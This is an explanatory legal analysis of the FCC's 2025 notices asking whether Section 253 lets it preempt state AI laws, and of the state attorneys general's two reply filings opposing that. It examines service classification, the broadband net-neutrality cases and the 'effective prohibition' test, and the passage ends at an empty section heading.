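# The State Attorneys General's Case Against FCC Preemption of State AI Laws

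## The FCC's question and the states' answer

On September 30, 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the federal agency that regulates communications by wire and radio, asked the public whether state and local laws on artificial intelligence (AI) might unlawfully block telecommunications service. If the agency concluded that they did, it could try to set those laws aside without a new act of Congress. The attorneys general of 22 US states and the District of Columbia responded that the FCC has no power to override state AI laws, in a filing dated December 17 and titled *Reply Comments of the States of Arizona, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware* (2025) ("the December filing"). On January 15, 2026, nineteen states repeated most of it, often word for word, in a second FCC proceeding, in *Reply Comments of the States of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Hawai'i*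 (2026) ("the January filing").

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer, and in most states the voters elect one. The office represents the state in court and enforces its consumer protection law by taking complaints, investigating companies and suing them. Both filings cite a suit that a group of states brought in October 2023 against Meta, the owner of Facebook, as an example of enforcement that already involves AI-enabled services. The attorneys general therefore had their own stake in the FCC's question. The law-firm blog Regulatory Oversight, which compared the two filings, describes them partly as an effort by attorneys general of both parties to defend their own authority.

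### Preemption and Section 253

Preemption is the displacement of state or local law by federal law. It follows from the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, under which federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Express preemption occurs when Congress states in a statute that it overrides certain state laws. Conflict preemption occurs when it is impossible to obey both the state and federal rules, or when the state rule obstructs Congress's purpose. Field preemption occurs when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law. Federal agencies can also preempt state law, but only within the authority Congress has delegated to them. The Supreme Court applied that limit to the FCC in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), which the attorneys general cite.

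The FCC's question is about express preemption, and it turns mostly on one provision, Section 253 of the Communications Act. Congress added the section in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, when it set out to end local telephone monopolies that the states themselves had sanctioned. The FCC outlines its working parts in the notice that contained the first AI question, *Build America: Eliminating Barriers to Wireline Deployments* (2025):

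- Subsection (a) is the prohibition. No state or local legal requirement may "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" anyone's ability to provide a telecommunications service, which is the offering to the public, for a fee, of transmission of a user's information without change in its form or content.
- Subsection (b) is an exception for state requirements that treat competitors neutrally and that are necessary for universal service (the policy of making service available to everyone), public safety and welfare, the quality of service or the rights of consumers.
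- Subsection (c) leaves states and localities in charge of their public rights-of-way, the streets and roadsides where companies lay cable. They may charge telecommunications companies fair and reasonable compensation for the use, provided that they disclose the charges and do not discriminate.
- Subsection (d) is the enforcement mechanism. After notice and public comment, the FCC must preempt a specific requirement that violates subsection (a) or (b), and only as far as necessary to correct the violation.

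The key words, "have the effect of prohibiting," cover what telecommunications lawyers call an effective prohibition, a state or local rule that does not ban a service outright but has the same result. The FCC has used subsection (d) against exclusive franchises, rules that shielded rural telephone companies from competition, costly obligations to build out a network, and duplicate fees for the use of rights-of-way. In 2018 it went further and issued general rulings against local freezes on construction permits and excessive fees for small wireless antennas. All of these rules concerned telecommunications companies or the land and poles on which they build. A state law on AI-generated political ads, for example, concerns neither, and the FCC had not tried to apply Section 253 to such a law before.

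The FCC uses a notice of inquiry to gather information before it proposes any rule. It uses a notice of proposed rulemaking to seek comment on proposed rules. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act, generally requires this step before an agency may adopt rules. A declaratory ruling states what existing law means and adopts no new rule. Each proceeding has its own docket number, and members of the public file comments, then reply comments that answer the first round.

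The FCC can't adopt a rule directly from a notice of inquiry, but the attorneys general were worried about a declaratory ruling. In paragraph 56 of the wireline notice, the FCC said that it may issue such rulings on its own motion and that nothing in Section 253 stops it from declaring a whole category of state laws inconsistent with subsection (a). Near the top of both filings, the states urge the FCC not to issue any such ruling on AI.

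### How AI entered a proceeding about permits

The FCC's notices draw on two federal initiatives from July 2025. On July 2, FCC chairman Brendan Carr announced a "Build America" agenda to speed up the construction of communications networks, largely by cutting back state and local permitting. Later that month, the White House published its AI Action Plan, a strategy for American leadership in AI. *Build America: Eliminating Barriers to Wireless Deployments* (2025), the FCC's wireless notice, quotes the plan's instruction to the agency to examine whether state AI rules hinder it in carrying out its duties and using its powers under the Communications Act.

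The White House's instruction concerned interference with the FCC's work, while Section 253(a) concerns interference with a company's ability to provide service. A state law could in theory complicate the FCC's work without stopping any carrier from providing service, and the agency would then have no basis to act under Section 253. So the FCC had to turn the White House's question into one it could address under its statute, and it did this in two different ways when it adopted both notices on September 30, 2025.

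The wireline notice, in docket 25-253, is a notice of inquiry about fiber, cable and copper networks. Nearly all of its 64 paragraphs deal with slow permits, high fees and local demands for free conduit or other payment in kind. AI appears in only one sentence, in paragraph 53, where the FCC invited comment on any other state or local requirement that blocks service. The FCC noted that AI was becoming more important in communications services and asked if it should consider whether state or local laws that "govern or limit uses of AI" block wireline telecommunications service, either outright or in effect. In the sentence before that, it asked about rules that force carriers to keep offering old-fashioned voice service. Carr did not mention AI in his accompanying *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2025), where he wrote about permits and a fiber crew in Malvern, Arkansas.

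Read literally, the sentence covers every state law that governs or limits any use of AI by anyone. The FCC asked about the effect on telecommunications, but it did not limit the question to laws about how telecommunications companies use AI. The attorneys general based much of their December filing on the question's breadth.

The wireless notice, in docket 25-276, is a notice of proposed rulemaking about cell towers and antennas, and its AI passage is longer and narrower. In paragraph 75 the FCC says that mobile operators use AI tools to manage their networks and improve performance, and asks whether state and local rules on the use of AI may effectively prohibit operators from providing service with those tools. Paragraph 76 contains the White House instruction and a reminder of the FCC's duties to promote better service and efficient use of spectrum. In paragraph 77 the agency asks how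 AI helps with those goals and how state rules get in the way, and asks commenters to "provide legal theories" on how Sections 253 and 332(c)(7) would allow it to preempt such rules. In paragraph 78 it asks for specific examples and asks whether state rules are too broad, too hard to implement or likely to delay AI infrastructure.

The second provision in that request, Section 332(c)(7) of the same Act, preserves state and local control over where companies place and build wireless facilities, with some limits. For example, localities may not prohibit wireless service, either outright or in effect.

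In a footnote to the January filing, the states called the FCC's request for legal theories an attempt "to crowdsource legal authority" and took it as evidence that Congress had provided none. That inference is weak, because agencies routinely invite comment on their own authority, and this invitation seems to have come from the commissioner who most doubted that the authority existed. Anna Gomez called the FCC's power in this area dubious, and in her *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) she thanked the chairman's office for accepting her edits, among them "seeking comment about our legal authority regarding Artificial Intelligence."

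Two gaps in the wireless notice help the states more. First, the FCC names no AI law in it. The FCC cites a National Conference of State Legislatures count of more than 75 AI measures adopted by 28 states and the Virgin Islands in 2025, but does not identify one that has hindered a carrier. It is more specific about local wireless restrictions, naming temporary bans on 5G in Keene, New Hampshire, and Easton, Connecticut, and quoting the municipal codes of several towns that make applicants prove a gap in coverage. Second, although the document is formally a notice of proposed rulemaking, the FCC proposed no rule on AI in it. The proposed rules at the end concern changes to existing towers, such as whether new equipment defeats a tower's disguise as a pine tree.

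### Who signed, and when

Philip Weiser, Colorado's attorney general and a Democrat, is the first signatory on both filings. The trade outlet Broadband Breakfast, in *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026), describes him as the leader of the effort. Both filings also quote one of his law journal articles and a speech in which he described AI as a type of software. He gave the speech on September 30, the day the FCC adopted its notices.

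Twenty other Democrats signed the December filing with him. Seven were from the West (Washington, Oregon, California, Nevada, Arizona, New Mexico and Hawaii), three from the Midwest (Minnesota, Wisconsin and Illinois), five from New England (Maine, Vermont, Massachusetts, Rhode Island and Connecticut) and five from the rest of the East (New Jersey, Delaware, Maryland, the District of Columbia and North Carolina). The two Republicans were Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and Derek Brown of Utah. Arizona, the District of Columbia, New Mexico, Rhode Island and Utah did not sign the January filing, but Michigan did. Eighteen attorneys general signed both. Without Utah, Tennessee was the only signatory with a Republican attorney general. The two texts are so alike that, as Regulatory Oversight notes, the reasons for signing only one may have nothing to do with substance.

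The states write in both filings that concern about business uses of AI runs "across the political spectrum." The signatures only weakly support this, since two of the 23 signers of the first filing were Republicans, and one of the 19 signers of the second. In May 2025, a larger and more politically mixed group of 40 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws (Colorado Attorney General's Office, 2025). The signers included the attorneys general of Ohio, South Carolina and South Dakota, all Republicans. None of the three signed either FCC filing, and neither did New York's Democratic attorney general, who had also signed the May letter. Perhaps some Republicans were more willing to lobby Congress than to oppose an agency under their own party's president, though neither filing explains the difference.

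The footnotes are better evidence than the signature pages that the issue spans the political spectrum. The state laws that the attorneys general cite as at risk include privacy statutes from Indiana, Kentucky, Montana, Nebraska and Texas, and a Florida statute on deepfakes (fabricated but realistic images, audio or video). Republican legislatures passed these laws, whatever those states' attorneys general thought of the FCC's inquiry.

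Published accounts disagree about the date of the December filing. The document is dated December 17, and the National Law Review's *State AG's Oppose FCC's Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* (2025) gives the same date. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced the filing on December 18 in a press release, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025), and Broadband Breakfast also dates the letter to that day. *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI*, by the law firm Duane Morris, puts the submission on December 19, the same day the legal news service Law360 published Brian Steele's report, *23 AGs Oppose FCC's Possible AI Law Preemption* (2025).

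The confusion over the date probably stems partly from that autumn's federal government shutdown. The FCC had originally set a reply deadline of December 17, but the shutdown moved the deadline for first-round comments from November 17 to November 18 and the reply deadline to December 18. The privacy group EPIC (2026) filed its reply in the same docket on December 18. The states most likely finished their document on December 17 and submitted it by the 18th. December 17 is the date to cite because it appears on the document. The Broadband Breakfast report did not appear until January 27, 2026, which can give the impression of a new event.

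The "23 state attorneys general" in several headlines are those of 22 states and the District of Columbia. According to the California Attorney General's Office release, Bonta "joined 23 attorneys general," which would make 24 with him, but the document has 23 signature blocks, including his. Across both filings, 24 different attorneys general took part, because Michigan's joined only in January.

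The shutdown had also delayed official publication of the wireless notice until December 1, so comments were due on December 31 and replies on January 15. A group of local governments asked for more time to reply, but the FCC (2026) refused. The states filed on January 15, the last day for replies.

### What the filings contain

Both documents are reply comments, in which the states formally respond to the trade associations and other groups that had supported preemption in the first round, including the US Chamber of Commerce and INCOMPAS, an association of communications and technology companies. Each has a short summary followed by four numbered parts. In the first part, the states contend that "artificial intelligence" is a broad and undefined term that covers much ordinary software, from film recommendations to medical diagnosis. The second part contains most of the legal argument: what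 Section 253 covers, how much a state rule must hinder a carrier before the section applies, and how clearly Congress must speak. In January the states expanded both parts to address Section 332(c)(7), which they say deals only with the placement and construction of wireless facilities and cannot apply to AI.

The third part covers what the states would lose. It lists the kinds of law they consider exposed to preemption: laws on deepfakes and AI-generated explicit material, telling consumers they are dealing with an AI, the use of AI to set rents, scams, the misuse of a person's identity, and the right to opt out of important automated decisions. Some of the citations are to statutes in force, which a preemption ruling would have struck at once, and others are to bills that legislatures were working on. The attorneys general plainly liked one example best, since it also appears in the summary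 of both filings. If the FCC could preempt state oversight of everything that involves AI, they write, it could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who had electronically filed a brief full of citations invented by a chatbot.

That example assumes the widest possible reading of the FCC's question. The agency had asked only about laws that prohibit telecommunications service or have that effect, and nobody at the FCC had suggested that attorney discipline does. But paragraph 53 states no limit that would exclude attorney discipline, and the fourth part of each filing is a complaint about this kind of vagueness.

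The states ask the FCC to "stand down" and let Congress decide first what preemption of state AI laws, if any, is appropriate. They do not claim that federal law could never displace theirs. The request had some urgency because the December filing is dated six days after President Trump signed an executive order that opened a separate route to preemption through the FCC.

Stripped of examples, the legal case in both filings consists of four arguments:

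1. AI is an information service, which federal law defines as the offering of a capability to generate, store, process or retrieve information by way of telecommunications, and the FCC has no authority over information services and so cannot preempt state laws about them.
2. State AI laws do not prohibit telecommunications service or have that effect, because they govern matters such as deepfakes, rents and scams, which have no real connection with a company's ability to enter the market or run a network.
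3. Congress has never clearly authorized the FCC to override state AI laws, and courts demand clear language before they read a statute as upsetting the balance between federal and state power or as handing an agency a question of such economic and political weight.
4. The notices are too vague to support any ruling, since the FCC did not define AI, name a state law that it might preempt or identify any harm to telecommunications, and it could not repair those defects without issuing a new notice.

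## Whether AI is a telecommunications service or an information service

The attorneys general put classification first, and much of the rest of their case leans on it. Set out as premises, the argument is:

1. AI is software that processes information.
2. Software that processes information is an information service.
3. The FCC cannot regulate information services.
4. An agency that cannot regulate an area cannot preempt state law in it.

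If all four hold, the FCC cannot preempt state AI laws. EPIC and two allied groups made a similar argument in joint comments, saying that Congress never gave the agency jurisdiction to preempt them. The argument works well for chatbots, shopping sites and most other products that state AI laws cover, but badly for the AI that carriers use to run their own networks. It also does not rule out preemption under Section 253, which Congress wrote to protect telecommunications service from state laws on any subject.

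### The definitions and the missing exception

Both definitions date from the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and are in 47 U.S.C. § 153. A telecommunications service carries the customer's information unchanged between points the customer chooses, and the definition applies "regardless of the facilities used." In an ordinary phone call, the caller picks the number and the words, and the phone company delivers the words as spoken.

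The statute defines an information service as the offering of a "capability" to create, obtain, store, change, process, retrieve, use or share information "via telecommunications." The definition excludes the use of such a capability to run a telecommunications system or manage a telecommunications service.

A company is a common carrier to the extent that it provides telecommunications service, and Title II of the Communications Act lets the FCC regulate its rates and practices. Information services come under Title I, whose general provisions give the FCC no comparable power.

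The December filing by the States of Arizona, California, et al. quotes the definition of an information service only up to the word "telecommunications," which leaves out the exception. The omission doesn't matter for the products the filing goes on to discuss, a ride-hailing app and a shopping site. But the FCC had asked about AI in "the provision of communications services," and the exception seems to describe a carrier's network software. A similar definition in the 1994 law on wiretapping digital networks, reprinted by CustomsMobile, excludes capabilities for a carrier's "internal management, control, or operation of its telecommunications network." The exception the States left out, which dates from 1996, lacks the word "internal," so it is arguably wider.

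Four examples give an idea of where the line falls:

- A chatbot that people reach over the internet is an information service. The user sends a question and receives text that the system has generated, so what comes back is not what went in.
- A ride-hailing app is an information service too. It takes in locations, matches a rider with a driver and calculates a price.
- A spam-call filter could go either way. If a phone company runs it inside the network to keep fraudulent traffic off its voice service, that looks like management of a telecommunications service, and the FCC has long treated features such as call blocking as part of ordinary phone service. If a software company sells the filter as an app, it is probably an information service. A filter that screens only text messages is harder to fit into the exception, because the FCC classified texting as an information service in 2018.
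- A system that routes calls across a carrier's network is the clearest case for the exception. No customer buys it, and it does nothing except operate the network.

In its comments, INCOMPAS (2025) lists AI tools that its members are developing, including call routing, spam and fraud detection, virtual agents that answer customers' questions, and text-to-speech for people with disabilities. The states reply that INCOMPAS confuses using software in a business with providing a telecommunications service. The states seem right about virtual agents and the "workforce management" that INCOMPAS also mentions, but wrong about routing, since a carrier cannot provide service without deciding where to send the traffic.

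But the exception does not turn a routing system into a telecommunications service. The carrier offers phone calls to the public and uses the routing system to help deliver them. So network AI falls in neither category. The states' label doesn't fit it, but that alone does not give the FCC general power over it.

Plenty of other AI is in neither category, because an information service must be an offering and must work "via telecommunications." A hospital that runs its own diagnostic model on its own machines offers nothing to anyone over a network. The same is true of a model that works offline on a phone. The claim that AI as such is an information service is therefore too broad, but the error does little harm to the states' case, because the FCC has even less basis for regulating software that never uses a communications network.

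The states also call AI a form of software, "something the FCC has never sought to regulate." This gives their case limited support, because the Communications Act does cover some software. Congress defined telecommunications equipment to include "software integral to such equipment" and upgrades to that software. The stronger argument is that the Act classifies what a company offers, and very little of what companies offer as AI is transmission.

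### What the two broadband cases decided

The states support the last two premises mainly with two appeals court decisions about net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block, slow or favor particular traffic.

The older decision is the D.C. Circuit's *Mozilla Corp. v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n* (2019), usually called *Mozilla v. FCC*. In an order released in 2018, the FCC reclassified broadband internet access from a telecommunications service to an information service and repealed most of its net neutrality rules. It also forbade states to impose the rules it had just repealed, or anything stricter than its remaining ones. The court accepted the reclassification, mainly because judges at the time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. It sent three matters back to the FCC. The Benton Institute's *FCC's Net Neutrality Proceeding Too Narrow,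 Vague to Address Remand* lists them as public safety, pole attachments and the Lifeline subsidy for low-income customers. The court also struck down the blanket ban on state rules.

The court's reasoning on that last point was roughly that the FCC needed a grant of power from Congress to displace state law and had none. The agency had given up its Title II power over broadband when it reclassified the service, and Title I is not an independent source of regulatory authority. The court did not accept a federal policy of leaving broadband alone as a substitute for a statute. The states quote its conclusion that where the FCC "lacks the authority to regulate, it equally lacks the power to preempt state law." Judge Stephen Williams dissented from this part because he thought the power to choose light regulation for an interstate service had to include some power to stop the states from undoing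 that choice.

The majority left open the possibility that a court might still find a particular state law preempted if that law actually conflicted with what remained of the FCC's order. The judges were not reviewing any state law, so they did not say which ones might be preempted.

The states also cite *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), a Sixth Circuit decision. In 2024, under a new majority, the FCC had moved broadband back into the telecommunications category and restored net neutrality rules, and companies challenged the order. The Supreme Court had by then ended deference to agencies' readings of statutes in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so the judges decided for themselves how best to read the statute. They held that broadband providers offer only an information service, and they set the order aside.

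The attorneys general quote a line from the opinion saying that everyone agrees edge providers offer an information service. Edge providers are companies such as Netflix, Amazon and Facebook, which supply content and services over the internet. The quotation is accurate, but nobody in the case disputed the point. The holding is more useful to the states, because if a company that merely connects people to Netflix offers a "capability" for retrieving information, then a company whose chatbot writes the answer surely does too. The decision has no bearing on whether the FCC may preempt state laws, and Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* notes that state net neutrality laws stayed in effect.

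The two cases also show that the claim that the FCC "cannot regulate information services" is only loosely true. The FCC's 2018 order made broadband an information service but kept disclosure rules for broadband providers, and the D.C. Circuit upheld those rules. INCOMPAS points out that companies offering phone calls over the internet must pay into the federal universal service fund, although the FCC has never formally placed them under Title II. The states' own footnotes include the qualification, quoting a 1990 decision that the FCC can't regulate a service that falls under neither its Title II jurisdiction nor its Title I jurisdiction over matters "incidental" to communication by wire.

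This residual power is called ancillary authority, and INCOMPAS argues that the FCC can rely on it where Section 253 does not apply. INCOMPAS cites two cases from the 1980s in which the Supreme Court let the FCC use it to preempt state and local rules on cable television. But the FCC has to tie the power to a specific duty that Congress gave it. In *Comcast v. FCC* (Tatel, 2010), the D.C. Circuit rejected the FCC's attempt to police an internet provider's network management because the FCC had not tied it to such a duty. INCOMPAS accepts that limit, and its argument concerns fees and conditions on laying fiber, which the FCC could at least plausibly tie to its universal service duty. It is hard to think of a comparable duty that a state law on deepfakes would frustrate.

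It would be more accurate for the states to start from the premise that the FCC has no general power over information services and needs specific statutory authority each time it acts on them. That premise is enough to defeat most theories for preempting state AI laws, but not a theory based on Section 253, because that section is a specific grant of authority.

### Why classification does not settle Section 253

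The idea that an agency must be able to regulate an area before it can preempt state law there goes back to *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). The FCC had tried to make state regulators use its method for depreciating telephone equipment when they set local phone rates. The Supreme Court ruled against the FCC because Congress had reserved regulation of purely local service to the states. The attorneys general quote the Court's statement that an agency may preempt state law only when acting "within the scope of its congressionally delegated authority."

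That test differs from the one in *Mozilla*. The Supreme Court asked whether Congress had delegated the power to preempt, while the D.C. Circuit asked whether the FCC could regulate the subject. The difference didn't matter in *Mozilla* because the FCC had neither power. It does matter under Section 253, where Congress itself barred state laws that prohibit telecommunications service or have that effect, and told the FCC in subsection (d) to preempt those laws. Neither provision requires the FCC to have power over whatever the state law regulates. The reservation of local matters in *Louisiana* doesn't help the states here either, because subsection (a) covers "any interstate or intrastate telecommunications service."

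City streets are the clearest exception to the states' last premise. The FCC has no authority to manage them or to decide how a city pays for repaving, but it can preempt an excessive fee for laying cable under a street. In *City of Portland v. United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit largely upheld the FCC's 2018 rulings on fees and construction freezes.

INCOMPAS makes the same point with an FCC order from 1999. Minnesota had agreed to give exclusive access to freeway land to a developer that would lay fiber there and lease the capacity wholesale. The FCC applied Section 253 anyway, concerned that the exclusive deal could keep other carriers from building their own lines. In INCOMPAS's reading, the effect on telecommunications service mattered, not the classification of the company the state was dealing with.

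Suppose a state AI law barred companies from letting an automated system block a phone call without human review. For a carrier that screens millions of calls a day, this might make phone service much harder to provide. The FCC could then ask whether the law violated Section 253(a) without first deciding what kind of service a call filter is. The states would probably reply that subsection (b)'s exemption for public safety and consumer protection covers the law, or that the burden isn't heavy enough to violate subsection (a). Both are good replies, but neither depends on how the call filter is classified.

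So classification can't block the FCC in every case, which is what the states want from it, but it is still useful as evidence. State laws about chatbots, rents and shopping sites mostly bind companies that use phone and data lines like any other customer, and a rule for a customer rarely stops the carrier from offering service. The attorneys general make this point when they call AI technologies "users of telecommunications." The point belongs to their separate argument about when a state law amounts to an effective prohibition, and I think that argument would achieve most of what they want from classification.

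### Lines that carry both kinds of service

The Sixth Circuit held in *In re MCP No. 185* that broadband, the main reason anyone lays new fiber, is an information service. This created a practical problem for the FCC because Section 253 protects telecommunications service. The FCC responds with the theory of commingled facilities, under which Section 253 protects a line that carries both kinds of service.

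The theory predates the AI question. In 2007 the FCC concluded that federal limits on local control over wireless sites would still apply to equipment that carried both mobile calls and mobile broadband. It took the same view of Section 253 in 2018, and in its September 2025 notice it asked what extra demands states and cities place on mixed-use lines. In June 2026 it proposed a rule under which it would presume a violation of Section 253 if a state or city exceeded new federal limits on permit times and fees on the grounds that a line might also carry other services. The agency reasons that a telecommunications line is still a telecommunications line when it also carries other traffic. It cites *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Gulf Power* (2002), in which the Supreme Court held that a cable company's attachment to a utility pole kept its legal protection when the cable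 also carried internet access.

This is fairly persuasive as a rule about physical lines. Some Oregon cities and Ann Arbor, Michigan, object that *Mozilla* rejected the commingling argument, but according to the FCC's account of their comments, the passage they rely on concerns networks that carry only broadband, not mixed lines. It is harder to say how much mixing the FCC needs. Its tentative conclusion covers any "infrastructure that enables the ability to provide telecommunications services," which might include a line that carries no such service today. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026) says this may be broader than the historical understanding.

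INCOMPAS wants the FCC to apply the commingling theory to fiber that serves AI data centers as well as ordinary customers. It warns that a city might require an AI-safety review before approving a fiber hut, but it names no city that does. If such a review delayed construction of a mixed-use line for months, the theory would give the FCC a decent case. But the theory protects only the line, and a deepfake sent over that line is not a telecommunications service.

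A looser version of the theory would reach much further. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the final June 2026 text, unlike the draft, names state regulation of broadband rates as an example of a burdensome requirement. The FCC takes the reasoning from ACA Connects, a trade group for smaller cable companies. The group argues that broadband makes a new network profitable, so a state that caps broadband prices may cause a company not to build the network, and then nobody gets telecommunications service over it either. Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs* reports that a cable industry group pressed the FCC in September 2026 to use its new rules against state rate regulation.

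Here the state law harms telecommunications only indirectly, by making an information service on the line less profitable and so discouraging a company from investing in the line. INCOMPAS makes a similar argument about AI. It says companies build fiber where they expect demand, and differing state laws leave them unsure where AI applications "will be viable." By that logic, almost any state AI law, including one on AI-set rents, could fall under Section 253 because it might reduce traffic and therefore construction. The FCC has not adopted this reasoning for AI, and a court would have good grounds to resist it, since the same reasoning could bring a state's corporate tax under Section 253.

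### Whether federal law keeps states out too

Classifying AI as an information service could also hurt the states' case. Under one line of legal authority, federal law keeps information services free from state as well as federal regulation. If that is correct, the attorneys general's argument puts their own laws at risk of preemption.

The leading case is the Eighth Circuit's *Charter Advanced Services v. Lange* (2018). Minnesota's utility regulators wanted to apply state telephone rules to Charter's internet-based phone service. Two of the three judges held that the service was an information service because it converted calls between internet format and the format of the traditional phone network. They then applied an earlier Eighth Circuit ruling that any state regulation of an information service conflicts with the federal policy of nonregulation. Minnesota therefore could not apply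 its telephone rules to Charter's service.

Two other circuits have since ruled for the states. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused to block California's net neutrality law. It reasoned that the FCC had given up its authority to impose such rules when it classified broadband as an information service, and so could not stop California from imposing them. In *New York State Telecommunications Association v. James* (2024), the Second Circuit upheld a New York law that requires internet providers to offer low-income households a basic plan for about $15 a month. It held that Congress had not barred states from regulating broadband rates, and that the FCC could not exclude states from an area where it had no authority itself. The Supreme Court declined to hear the New York case in December 2024. The example of a burdensome requirement in the FCC's June 2026 proposal is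 the same kind of law that the Second Circuit upheld.

The Supreme Court also declined to review *Lange*, on October 21, 2019, three weeks after *Mozilla*. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, agreed with denying review but doubted that an agency's policy of not regulating is "Law" that can override state law under the Supremacy Clause. *The Preemption Predicament Over Broadband Internet Access Services*, a Federalist Society Review article, contends that the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Mozilla* practically invited states to test the limits of conflict with federal policy, and warns of "Death by Fifty State Regulatory Cuts." That is a serious policy objection to a patchwork of state rules, but it does not identify a statute that forbids one.

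*Lange* also looks like a poor fit for AI laws because it concerned utility regulation of a service that customers used as a telephone. Read literally, its rule would void state consumer protection law for every website, and the suit against Meta that the attorneys general cite could hardly proceed. Even the FCC's 2018 order did not go that far, since it left fraud, taxation and general commercial dealings to the states.

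The FCC would also have trouble using *Lange* together with Section 253. By the agency's own figures, internet-based calling accounts for more than 75% of retail fixed voice subscriptions. If those calls are an information service, as the Eighth Circuit held Charter's to be, then most home and office phone lines offer no telecommunications service for Section 253 to protect, unless something else on the same line qualifies. The FCC's express preemption power depends on telecommunications services, so that power shrinks each time the agency reclassifies one as an unregulated information service.

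But *Lange* still binds federal courts in seven states, including Minnesota, which signed both filings, and Nebraska, whose privacy statute is among the laws the attorneys general consider at risk. A company challenging a state AI law there could quote the states' own description of AI as "a classic information service."

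## When a state AI law would "effectively prohibit" telecommunications service

Whether Section 253 preempts a state law depends on the law's effect on telecommunications service, so the states' case rests mostly on their second argument, that their AI laws have no such effect. That argument holds for nearly every law on their list. INCOMPAS and the US Chamber of Commerce both named state AI laws in their comments, but neither showed that any of those laws had stopped a phone company from offering a service, or even slowed one down. The argument would fail for a state law that kept a carrier from using the automation it needs to move traffic, but neither group pointed to such a law.

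### Two wordings of one test

The test comes from the FCC's 1997 decision in *California Payphone Association*. Huntington Park, a small city near Los Angeles, had banned payphones from outdoor private property in its business district, and an association of payphone companies asked the FCC to preempt the ordinance. The FCC said that a local rule has the effect of prohibiting service when it "materially inhibits or limits" a company's ability to compete in a fair and balanced legal environment. It let the ordinance stand because the companies had not shown that putting their phones indoors or on the sidewalk would be impractical or uneconomic.

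Four years later, the Ninth Circuit went further. In *City of Auburn v. Qwest* (2001), it treated Section 253(a) as preempting any local rule that "may" prohibit service, so a carrier could win by pointing to a long application form and an official with wide discretion to say no. The court misread the statute. Congress wrote that no state or local law "may prohibit" service, which forbids actual prohibitions but does not void every law that might someday lead to one.

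The Eighth Circuit rejected the *Auburn* reading in *Level 3 Communications v. City of St. Louis* (2007), a case about the fees St. Louis charged Level 3 for running cable under its streets. Level 3 could not name a service it would have offered without the fees, and it lost. The planning newsletter CP&DR quotes the court's rule that a company must show "actual or effective prohibition, rather than the mere possibility of prohibition." The court required proof of an existing material interference, though not of a complete barrier.

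The next year, the Ninth Circuit decided *Sprint Telephony PCS v. County of San Diego* (2008). Sprint claimed that the county's 2003 zoning ordinance, which restricted where wireless companies could build and required permits, was unlawful on its face. A trial judge permanently barred the county from enforcing the ordinance, and three appeals judges agreed. A larger panel then reheard the case, overruled *Auburn* and ruled for the county. The judges said that some rules would still go too far. For example, a county could not require all wireless equipment to be underground if the carrier had evidence that the equipment works only above ground. In *9th circuit court of appeals reverses auburn case*, Thompson (2008) wrote that carriers challenging local rules in the Ninth Circuit would now face a higher burden.

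The attorneys general quote *Sprint*'s statement that a regulation "would have to actually prohibit or effectively prohibit" service, a phrase the Ninth Circuit took from *California Payphone*. In the December filing, the States of Arizona, California, Colorado, et al. also quote the "materially inhibit" wording from a different 1997 FCC order, without disputing it. Both sides therefore accept roughly the same standard and disagree mostly about proof. Under the FCC's wording, it is enough that a regulation seriously hinders a carrier's ability to compete. *Sprint* and *Level 3* also require the carrier to show that the hindrance is real.

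When both companies asked the Supreme Court to review their cases, the Justice Department told the justices that the two appeals courts had been right to require an actual effect. The Court declined both cases on June 29, 2009, according to the Oklahoma Municipal League's *Telecommunication Case U.S. Supreme Court Denies Cert*. The denials did not mean that the Court agreed with the appeals courts, and the FCC can cite other decisions more favorable to its position. The Tenth Circuit, for example, ruled in 2004 that Santa Fe's rent for street access and its demand for extra conduit raised a carrier's costs enough to be prohibitive.

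### The 2018 order and what survived of it

The FCC gave the test its broadest form in the Small Cell Order of September 2018. The agency said a rule can violate Section 253(a) by materially inhibiting a carrier from "introducing new services or otherwise improving service capabilities," even where customers already have coverage. It also concluded that fees for small antennas are prohibitive when they exceed a city's reasonable costs, because carriers need so many antennas that small overcharges add up. The order gave cities 60 days to decide on a small antenna for an existing structure and 90 days for one that needs a new structure.

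In its 2025 wireless notice, the FCC asked whether to write this reading into its rules. A state or local requirement would then effectively prohibit service whenever it prevented a carrier from improving its coverage, capacity, speed, latency (the delay before data arrives) or reliability. This should worry the states more than anything else in either notice, because mobile operators use AI to make these improvements. A state that seriously restricted AI in network management could therefore violate Section 253(a) even if no customer lost service.

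In *City of Portland v. United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit upheld most of the 2018 order, including the fee limits and deadlines. It accepted the FCC's explanation that the test "applies a little differently in the context of 5G," where local fees and design rules are more likely to have a prohibitive effect. Judge Daniel Bress dissented on the fees because he did not think the FCC had shown that every fee above cost amounts to a prohibition.

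The court struck down part of the FCC's rule on how antennas look. It agreed that local design rules must be reasonable, but rejected the requirement that they be no more burdensome than the rules for other infrastructure, because the statute's comparison covers only functionally equivalent wireless services. It also rejected the requirement that they be "objective," which the FCC had neither defined nor adequately explained. The FCC's two September 2025 notices conflict on whether the court also struck down the requirement that cities publish their design rules in advance. The FCC says in the wireless notice that this requirement survived, but in the wireline notice it groups advance publication with the requirements the court struck down.

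INCOMPAS acknowledges that the Ninth Circuit relied partly on a kind of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court has since ended, but argues that the plain text leads to the same result. That may be right for fees and permits, but a court reviewing an FCC ruling on AI laws would decide for itself what Section 253(a) means, and the states could ask it to require the kind of proof that *Sprint* and *Level 3* did.

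### The exceptions, and the separate rule for towers

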